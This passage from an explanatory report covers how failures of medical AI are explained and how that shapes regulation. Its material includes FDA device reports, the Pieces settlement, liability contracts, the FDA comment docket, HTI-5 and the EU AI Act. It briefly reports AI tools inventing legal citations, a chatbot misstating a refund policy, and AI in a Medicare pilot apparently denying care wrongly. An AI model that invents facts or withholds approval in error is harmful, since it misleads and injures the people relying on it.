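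The researchers found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. About half the recalls therefore had no warning in the public record, or none that a search by manufacturer and device name could find.

A hospital might take the usage code as a reason to train its staff. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when people use a device in conditions unlike those its maker tested, and they recommend better clinical studies. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This supports the recommendation, but the gap could reflect other differences between the devices. After adjusting for other features, devices with no information about a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which again includes no effect.

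The four analyses cover overlapping groups of devices, yet each has a different largest category.

| Analysis | What it counted | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Australian researchers | Main problem in 266 reports | Data capture, 82% |
| Lin and colleagues | Reasons for 113 recalls | Software, 75% |
| Babic and colleagues | Event type in 943 reports | Malfunction, 91% |
| Ren and colleagues | Problems on record for 43 recalled devices | Usage, 12 devices |

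Someone who wanted to blame data, software or users could find a published figure to quote. The categories are based on different questions, so the figures can all be correct, but none shows how often bad training data causes harm.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on the market. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (republished by Tuoi Tre News, 2026), compared the FDA's records from before and after the change.

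Before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. One of them argues that the product was safer without AI.

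Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them.

Reports rose from eight in three years to at least 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many a year. But the records do not show how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they otherwise would not have reported.

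It is also unclear which part of TruDi failed. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the location of the instruments, which may depend on a different part of the system. An investigator would need the logs from each operation, the software version and the number of operations before and after the update. FDA reports often lack such detail, and the agency warns against using them alone to assign blame.

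Integra is therefore right that the reports do not prove a causal link, but they do not rule one out. A hospital must decide whether to keep using the system while the question is open, and a sharp rise in reports is a good reason to ask the vendor for those logs.

Medtronic gave the FDA and Reuters different explanations for reported failures of its AI-assisted heart monitors. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of these incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that some of the incidents came from problems with how data were displayed, and that none had harmed a patient. It declined to explain each incident fully. Both explanations could be true if a poor display confused users, but they suggest different fixes, since confusion could be addressed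 by training and a display problem by a better display.

The FDA now has fewer people to check such explanations. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key unit had left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The unit's scientists tested devices' algorithms in varied clinical situations and checked whether performance declined over time. A health department spokesman said the FDA was still applying rigorous standards and recruiting.

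### Errors as false advertising

A regulator with no authority over medical devices can classify the same kind of error differently. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. The two sides settled in September 2024, with Pieces denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty.

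This approach avoids most of the difficulties with MAUDE. The state only had to ask whether the company could support its number, without having to trace an injury to a particular summary or decide whether the data, the software or a nurse was at fault.

A rate that low is hard to verify. By a standard statistical rule, if reviewers check *n* independent cases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To support a rate of one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe" and on whether the reviewers compared each summary with the full patient record.

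The settlement therefore dealt with the company's evidence and what it told customers. If Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Hospitals can use this information to judge the claim and decide how closely staff need to check the summaries. The settlement did not require Pieces to retrain its model or hospitals to stop using it.

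## How explanations affect spending

Texas made Pieces justify its published error rate, but left the company and its customers to decide how much to spend on data, testing or monitoring. The claim that vendors' descriptions steer such decisions has three parts: wording changes what people think should be done, their opinions change budgets, and the new budgets favour data. Psychologists have often tested how wording affects judgement, though seldom with AI. There is less evidence about budgets, and most of it consists of counts of papers, news reports or hospitals rather than amounts of money.

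### One word in a crime report

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. Each student then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and more jobs.

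Among those who read about a beast, 74% chose enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When the psychologists repeated the study online with reports that differed by a single word, the shares were 71% and 54%. Most readers of either version wanted enforcement, and the metaphor changed the answer of roughly one person in six. When the psychologists asked which part of the report had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics, and only 3% of the students and 7% of the online readers pointed to the metaphor.

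The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out. Given four topics to investigate before advising the city, 40% of the "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" readers. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. If this carries over to AI, an investigator who first hears "data problem" may ask for the training data and never ask whether the hospital tested the program.

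Other experiments give mixed evidence on how robust the effect is. It persisted in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where Thibodeau and Boroditsky let people choose from a list of solutions. It also persisted in their *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), although public opinion on crime had shifted by then. But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they measured people's preferences before they read the text. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

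Unlike a metaphor, a vendor's explanation asserts a cause. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of calling refugees a "flood", which makes a fence look like a natural response though it doesn't identify why people are coming. Someone told that the training data were wrong has a reason to ask for better data. Real explanations may therefore influence people more than these metaphors did. On the other hand, a hospital committee knows more about its wards than the participants knew about Addison, and it usually hears from clinicians as well as the vendor.

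In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested whether wording changes how much people think someone should pay. Participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. One report said that he tore her costume, and the other that the costume tore. People who read that he tore it wanted him to pay about 50% more than those who read the other report, and the wording still mattered when people could watch the video. A vendor makes a similar choice when it writes "the training data contained errors" instead of "we trained the model on reports we had not checked". But the participants were individuals suggesting a fine that nobody had to pay, so the experiment is only limited evidence of how a hospital would spend its budget.

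People may also readily blame the human in an AI failure. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes of cars in which a person and a machine shared control. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the person more than the machine. This suggests that a vendor who blames the user could easily persuade the public. However, the researchers varied what happened in the crashes, not how a company described them, so the result does not show that a vendor's wording affects blame.

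### What companies publish

Research papers are a visible but indirect sign of what companies pay for. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability.

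The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation. This is evidence against the claim that vendors neglect evaluation, but most of the testing work concerned models before release. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to sort the papers and roughly estimated that only 15% to 35% of the work on testing dealt substantively with systems in use.

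The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for topics where deployed AI could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered any of these topics. The table gives some of the counts, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions.

| Topic | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
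| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Hallucinations, factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine but twice as much on hallucinations and other errors. The count for medicine is probably too low for both, because the search looked for a few words such as "hospital" and "clinician". It would have missed a paper on reading X-rays that used none of them.

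The small number of papers doesn't prove that companies spend little, because a company can monitor its product closely and publish nothing. It may do so partly because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, its findings could expose it to lawsuits. They also attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a school of thought that emphasises catastrophic risks from the model itself. Neither cause depends on how a vendor explained its last failure. Their observation most relevant to such explanations is that companies' occasional reports on risk deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore profitable uses that may do as much harm.

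Advice to AI companies does not focus on data either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents, including government guidance, a draft European code of practice and academic papers. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 of them, data governance for 57 and monitoring after release for 50. If vendors' talk of bad data had shaped this advice, data governance would probably rank higher. But these are proposals, mostly for developers of the most advanced models, and the report warns that the counts do not reflect how many organisations adopted each measure.

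Testing whether budgets favour data would require comparing a vendor's spending on training data with its spending on evaluation, and neither of these counts allows that comparison. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI, which pays people to label and write training data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. That figure gives some idea of the sums involved, but it does not show whether vendors spend more on data than on evaluation, because Scale AI also sells evaluation and not all of its customers were AI vendors.

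### What hospitals test, and what it costs

More is known about hospitals' testing than about vendors' budgets. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. A federal brief reported higher shares for 2024, roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean a thorough test or a cursory one.

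Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test AI models locally. A poor hospital may fully accept that it should test a model but lack the staff to do it, even with a better explanation of the last failure.

It would also help if vendors did more of the testing. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of the documentation for 12 of Epic's models. Most of the documentation explained the model's purpose, its data and how Epic had measured accuracy, but it was weak on whether the models were fair, reliable and useful. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data, and almost none of the documentation compared the benefit of early warnings with the harm of false alarms. The review is five years old and covers one vendor.

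A local audit takes months but costs little. Jonathan Lu, who co-wrote the review, later helped audit two models at Stanford that predict which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can talk to them about the care they want. According to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), the work took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $11,500, or $5,750 per model.

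Repeating such an audit every year for 20 models would take a hospital 1,150 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Software could do part of the work, but someone would still have to decide what to do when a model's performance fell. The vendor usually pays for retraining, so a hospital has a financial reason to prefer it even if it has never heard the vendor's explanation.

### What the press records

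News reports describe what organisations did, or said they would do, after a failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, using one news article for each entry. A language model listed the responses described in each article, then gave each list up to five of 32 labels. In total, 6,893 entries received 23,994 labels.

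The most common label was "incident investigation", with 2,250, followed by "incident reporting", with 2,163. Courts and law enforcement had 1,635. "Data governance" was not among the leading labels in any of the three collections, and the leading labels' counts imply that it had at most about 1,700, or 7% of the total. The label is also a poor proxy for data curation, because the model was given only its name and could have applied it to a privacy measure.

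Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in about 20% to 25% of the entries, depending on the collection. That is more than one would expect if companies' explanations reliably kept people from considering limits. But the study's category is broad enough to include OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind people to take breaks, which doesn't prevent anyone from using it.

All these figures count reported responses, not money spent or harm prevented, and a promised repair gets the same label as a finished one. Journalists hear about lawsuits and official investigations more often than about retrained models or new tests, so the counts probably understate spending on both data and evaluation.

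Explicit denial was rare, accounting for 288 labels (1.2% of the total). That fits most of the recent AI company cases described earlier, in which the vendor admitted that something had gone wrong and the dispute was over the cause. There are three reasons to think the figure is too low.

- A company that stays silent rarely gives a journalist anything to report.
- The model's instructions were to look for corrective steps, and it set aside 2,803 entries in which it found none. Some of those companies may simply have denied the problem.
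- The study's rules treat a legal defence as part of the lawsuit and not as a denial. By those rules, OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would not count.

People also found denial hard to recognise. When two people labelled the same 300 entries, they agreed on 20 denials, but each also labelled at least ten entries as denials that the other did not.

A few of the cases that Popchanovska and colleagues trace in detail involve money. American courts penalised lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that an AI tool had invented. Two lawyers and their firm paid $5,000, and two firms in California had to pay $31,000 to the other side. The lawyers should have checked the citations, but the entries report no restriction on the tools. The users therefore bore the cost, and other lawyers could make the same mistake.

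The largest sum was lost outside court. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a false statement about a space telescope in a promotional video, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google then announced a programme of outside testers and more internal testing. The study does not link this response to the fall in the shares, but the promise of more testing did follow an expensive error.

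### A worked budget

A hospital can overspend on the wrong remedy even if everyone describes the failure honestly. If it uses a program 10,000 times a year and the program is wrong 4% of the time, the program makes 400 errors. Staff who catch half of them let 200 through, and the expected harm is proportional to that number if each uncaught error is equally harmful.

The hospital is considering three remedies. Retraining the program on better data would cut the error rate to 3%. A second check of every case would raise the share of errors caught to 80%. The third remedy is to limit the program to 6,000 cases. The cost comparison assumes that retraining costs the vendor $60,000, a second check takes three minutes, a case takes six minutes longer without the program, and staff time costs $100 an hour. All these numbers are invented.

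| Remedy | Uncaught errors | Errors avoided | Yearly cost | Who pays first | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 150 | 50 | $60,000 | Vendor | $1,200 |
| Second check, 80% caught | 80 | 120 | $50,000 | Hospital | $417 |
| Limit to 6,000 cases | 120 | 80 | $40,000 | Hospital | $500 |
| Second check, 55% caught | 180 | 20 | $50,000 | Hospital | $2,500 |

The second check is the best choice if it works as planned, but staff who trust the program may add little by looking again. If they catch only 55% of the errors, the check becomes the worst choice. It needs to catch more than 62.5% to beat better data and more than 70% to beat the limit on use.

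Before paying for a year of checking, the hospital could measure what share of errors staff catch by adding 100 known errors to a set of practice cases. If staff caught 80, the true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is above both cut-offs. Staff may be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested, so the hospital should repeat the exercise later without warning.

As with the portable X-rays, a test of the program could show that its errors are concentrated in certain cases. If the 4,000 excluded cases accounted for 280 of the 400 errors, limiting use would leave 60 uncaught errors, fewer than any other option, not counting doctors' own mistakes in the excluded cases. The remedies can also be combined. If the errors were spread evenly, better data and the limit would together leave 90 errors, and adding a second check that caught 80% would leave 36.

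A hospital that considered only its own costs would choose better data, because the vendor pays for it. In this example, better data is the most expensive way to avoid an error unless the second check fails. The hospital could make this choice even if the vendor misled no one, and may feel that it got the better data for free.

The comparison is very different for the vendor. If 50 similar hospitals use the program, one round of retraining avoids 2,500 errors at $24 per error, while every hospital has to pay for its own second check. This is the best argument for spending on data, but it holds only if the data is at fault and the improvement carries over to all 50 hospitals, which somebody has to test.

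### What the contract says

The table assigns each cost to whoever controls the remedy, but a contract can shift it to the other party. If the hospital pays $10 per use of the program, limiting use would save it $40,000 in fees, exactly enough to cover the extra staff time, and the vendor would lose that income. If the hospital pays a flat yearly fee, it would bear the whole cost of the limit and the vendor would lose nothing. The vendor could therefore strongly resist the limit under per-use pricing, while the hospital's finance department could do so under a flat fee.

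Contracts can also tie payment directly to the explanation. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from the hospital, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $200,000. The vendor must reimburse the hospital up to that cap if the product was defective, but owes nothing if staff departed from the instructions or if the fault lay in records that the hospital supplied.

| Accepted cause | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
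|---|---|---|
| A software bug | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| The vendor's own training data | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| The hospital's records, used to train the program locally | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Use outside the instructions | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Under these terms, the vendor has no financial reason to blame the data rather than the software. Who pays depends on whose data it was and whether the staff followed the manual. Local training, which improved some sepsis predictions, could shift responsibility for a fault from the vendor to the hospital. The terms could also influence the first description of an error, since both sides know what each explanation will cost them.

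Real contracts have gone further in the vendor's favour. In a 2009 JAMA article, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in hospital software contracts, which shifted liability to doctors, nurses and hospitals even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. The rationale was that trained clinicians should notice when the software is wrong. A hospital that signs such a clause pays for the vendor's mistakes whatever their cause, so the vendor has less reason to look for the cause. In a 2024 New England Journal of Medicine article on liability for medical AI, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to bargain for better terms, including a promise from the vendor to cover certain losses. A large hospital system is more likely to get such terms than a small rural hospital.

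A contract between a vendor and a hospital does not bind the patient, who may be able to sue either of them. A court also does not have to accept a company's account of who was responsible. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline then refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

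## How explanations enter standards and rules

A contract decides who pays for a failure at one hospital, while a rule can decide this for every vendor and hospital in a country, including those that have never had the failure. If vendors' descriptions of failures push rules towards data, vendors can be expected to ask regulators for rules about data, and regulators to write them. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked all interested parties the same questions about AI devices, so their answers can be compared directly.

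### What the FDA asked

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025, docket FDA-2025-N-4203), FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It said that makers mostly test them on past records or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It listed changes that can make a device worse after release, including new clinical practices, different patients, different inputs and new hospital equipment. It called these "data drift", which is close to what engineers call dataset shift. It added that users' behaviour, workflow and new clinical guidelines can also affect performance.

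The six groups of questions covered the measures people use, their methods and equipment for monitoring, their sources of data after release, the signs that should trigger a closer look, how clinicians' habits affect a device over time, and any remaining barriers and incentives.

The FDA did not ask how vendors chose or cleaned their training data. Its question about "data quality" concerned the records that a monitoring system collects after the sale. The question closest to data curation was about how makers use clinical outcomes and feedback when they update a model. The FDA also did not ask when a hospital should stop using a device, though respondents could address that under a question about responding to worse performance.

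The FDA also wrote that it was not proposing any policy. The commenters had no draft rule to attack, and several attacked one anyway.

### How makers, hospitals and patients answered

The FDA received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers mostly argued that the agency needed no new rules. AdvaMed, their largest American lobby group, wrote that the FDA should not "build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", as quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. AdvaMed wanted the agency to rely on makers' quality management systems, the written procedures a company uses to design, check and correct its products. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) listed what those procedures already cover, such as gathering feedback, handling complaints and dealing with faulty products.

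The makers are right that a second set of procedures for the same device would cost money and could produce conflicting instructions. But a complaints procedure starts only when somebody complains, and a gradual decline may give nobody a reason to. Suppose the X-ray program catches 90% of collapsed lungs when it is new, and 80% after a hospital replaces its scanners. A small hospital with 20 such patients a year would expect two misses a year before the change and four after it. Even with no decline, it would have four or more misses in about 13% of years by chance. A large hospital with 100 such patients a year would expect 10 misses before and 20 after, and with no decline it would have 20 or more in about 0.2% of years.

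MDMA also argued that a "locked" model, which does not change after release, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after it goes on sale. It thought special monitoring might suit models that keep learning. This is the most important disagreement in the docket because it concerns the source of drift. MDMA locates the danger in changes to the model, but most of the changes on the FDA's list happen in the hospital, and a locked model cannot adapt to them. For example, the patients had changed when the sepsis alerts multiplied in the first weeks of COVID-19.

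The American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 members, agreed with the FDA about drift and wanted vendors to deal with it, writing that they "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It asked for standards that would set performance measures for vendors, thresholds for further evaluation, and a duty to tell users how a product is performing. Riskier devices would be monitored continuously and others retested periodically. The association noted that rural hospitals often lack the staff to monitor AI, and the arithmetic above suggests that many also have too few patients to do so.

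The association also wanted new fields in the FDA's reports of device problems, one for the algorithm's stability and one for any difference between the training data and a hospital's patients. It complained that the reporting tool offers only malfunction, injury or death. The complaint overlooks the form's more detailed codes, but it is fair about drift.

In the same letter, the association asked the FDA to confirm that none of this would apply to decision-support tools that fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. It argued that clinicians review these tools' advice independently and that some of the tools exist for only a few months. The first argument is weak because clinicians often accept wrong suggestions. The exemption would also benefit hospitals that build such tools themselves, since the duties the association wants for vendors could otherwise fall on its own members.

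The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose 5,500 members work on health data, went furthest. AMIA (2025) wanted continuous monitoring for drift to be standard practice. It asked for measures of patient outcomes, usability and how people work with the device, as well as accuracy, with separate results by age, sex, race and income. A decline would trigger a new validation or a correction. If a device served one group worse, the remedy might be recalibration, retraining or new guidance on its use. AMIA also wanted hospitals to have oversight committees that include informaticians, the profession it represents.

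Patients described failures in ways none of these measures would fully capture. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience a misfiring device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed.

| Who | Main concern | What they asked for | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed and MDMA | Duplicate rules | Existing quality procedures; extra monitoring only in special cases | Vendors, as now |
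| American Hospital Association | Bias, invention and drift that hospitals cannot see | Monitoring standards and new report fields | Vendors |
| American College of Surgeons | Performance after release | Monitoring, but not by surgeons | Vendors |
| AMIA | Drift and unequal performance | Continuous monitoring with triggers for action | Vendors and hospital committees |
| Patients | Burdens that nobody counts | Disclosure, and measures of patients' experience | Vendors and hospitals |

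These answers do not fit the claim about vendors very well. No commenter quoted in press accounts of the docket argued that better training data would make monitoring unnecessary, though the press quoted only a few of the comments. The makers resisted new duties of every kind. The hospitals framed their concerns in terms of data, asking for a comparison between training data and patients, and called for monitoring on that basis.

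Groups that agreed about the cause still disagreed about the remedy. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's focus on drift "timely and essential" but opposed a separate framework. Each group's request is easier to predict from who would have to pay than from how the group described the problem.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not yet imposed a new monitoring duty on makers. It has funded research, consulted again and scheduled guidance that will not be legally binding.

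The FDA's most direct response is a contract with ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies medical device safety. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He gave no timetable or price. A summary by the physician Yesil (2026), *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes 12 months of data from participating hospitals, public dashboards, and recruitment until March 2027. Pooling cases from many hospitals could reveal declines in performance that a small hospital would miss, but hospitals that volunteer may be better than others at monitoring their devices.

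The agency is also paying for evaluation. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a method that uses language models as a "jury" to assess AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations, far more than the one radiologist who graded Med-Gemini's reports could manage. But models trained on similar reports may share the same mistakes, and they might not flag "basilar ganglia" if it appeared often in their training data.

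In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking about risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments showed the same division. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted makers held accountable for these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Business groups did not reject the whole idea. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do.

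In the year to September 2027, the FDA plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI and finalize its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their lives (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The 2025 draft covers training data, testing and monitoring together.

One American rule favours retraining. Since 2022 the law has let a device maker submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the device and must include how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can retrain the model within the plan's limits without applying again, which makes retraining quicker than it used to be. No comparable law requires every maker of an AI device to measure whether the device needs retraining.

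### The label on AI in health records

The FDA never reviews many of the predictive tools that hospitals use, and it did not review the Epic Sepsis Model before its release. The main federal rule for these tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health records software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

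Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to come with a kind of label. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the label had 31 entries, or "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, and the data it had learned from. Other entries covered the developer's validation of the tool, its measured performance, and the plans for updating it and checking on it after release. The same rule gave developers a duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC called the label an "AI model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

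HTI-1 required disclosure about data, evaluation and monitoring in one document. It did not require hospitals to run tests, but it gave them the vendor's figures to test against. A document like this might have made hospitals aware of Epic's definition of sepsis before they turned on its alerts.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would end the requirement (Federal Register, 2025). It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still eliminates the model cards, one of the main changes listed in *ONC Finalizes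 HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The label and the risk-management duty end on 28 December 2026.

ONC gave three reasons for the change, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the whole rule, so it gives little indication of what the label cost. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents lower costs for developers as a direct purpose of the change.

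A large majority of those who commented on the label opposed removing it. Some answered the point about clinicians by saying that the people who needed the label were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, and who would read it before anyone used the tool on a patient. This is a good answer because evidence that nurses ignore a label on a night shift does not show whether a purchasing committee uses it. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the model cards as among the few federal transparency rules for AI in healthcare.

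ONC's argument about the FDA has a gap because many decision-support tools are not legally medical devices, so the FDA does not review them. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA's future monitoring standards to exclude these tools too. If the FDA agrees, no federal rule will require vendors to check how well these tools work after release, although the rule against discrimination will still apply.

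Records vendors broadly welcomed HTI-5. The EHR Association (2026), which represents them, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention the model cards. If vendors helped to end the model cards, they helped to end a duty to disclose training data as well as the cards' other disclosures. A dislike of paperwork would explain that better than the idea that vendors steer rules towards data.

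Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Schabacker advised them to do something similar in November, comparing the disclosure he wanted from suppliers to a nutrition label. Small hospitals have less power to insist on this, as with other contract terms.

Another government programme shows what a buyer can learn by checking vendors' work. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic summarises records from the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and an unfinished website. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 that remained, bringing the total to 84%. The AI may have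 been right to pass on some doubtful cases, so the reversals may not all be errors. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, and without these counts nobody could have asked whether the AI was withholding approval in error.

### Four duties in the European AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, covers data, testing and monitoring in one law, the AI Act. It sets duties for vendors of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Four of its articles correspond to the remedies at issue.

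| Article | What the vendor must do | How exact the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test it before sale | The vendor sets the measures and thresholds, but must do so in advance |
| 10, data | Manage and examine the data used for training, validation and testing | Eight listed practices, plus standards for the data themselves |
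| 15, accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, maintain it, and state it in the instructions | No minimum figure |
| 72, monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan | In proportion to the risk; hospitals may supply the data |

In the X-ray case, Article 10 would require the vendor to ask whether its data represented the hospitals where it meant to sell the program, including any that use portable machines. Article 9 would require it to test the program against a threshold chosen beforehand and to consider foreseeable misuse. Article 15 would require it to state the program's accuracy in the instructions. Article 72 would require it to keep gathering evidence after the sale, which might reveal that portable images were causing problems.

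Despite its title, "Data and data governance", Article 10 partly concerns evaluation, because it covers the data that vendors use for testing. It also requires vendors to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A vendor that used cost as a proxy for medical need would have to write that down, and an auditor could question it.

The EU AI Act's standard for errors in data became more realistic as the law developed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete". The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. Few vendors could have met the original standard, and one that did could still have sold a program with a badly chosen target.

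Of the four articles, Article 10 gives the vendor the most detailed requirements. Article 15 does not specify how accurate a system has to be, and Article 72 lets the vendor decide much of what to monitor. It also depends on hospitals to report patients' outcomes. Since the hospitals' own monitoring has to follow the vendor's instructions, a vague plan from the vendor could weaken monitoring by both.

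### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Two of its proposals concerned monitoring plans and sensitive data.

The original Act required the Commission to produce a compulsory template for vendors' monitoring plans. The proposal would replace the template with guidance, so vendors would still need a plan but would have more freedom over its contents. This would help companies whose products do not fit a standard form, but it would also make plans harder to compare and make it easier for vendors to leave out unfavorable measurements.

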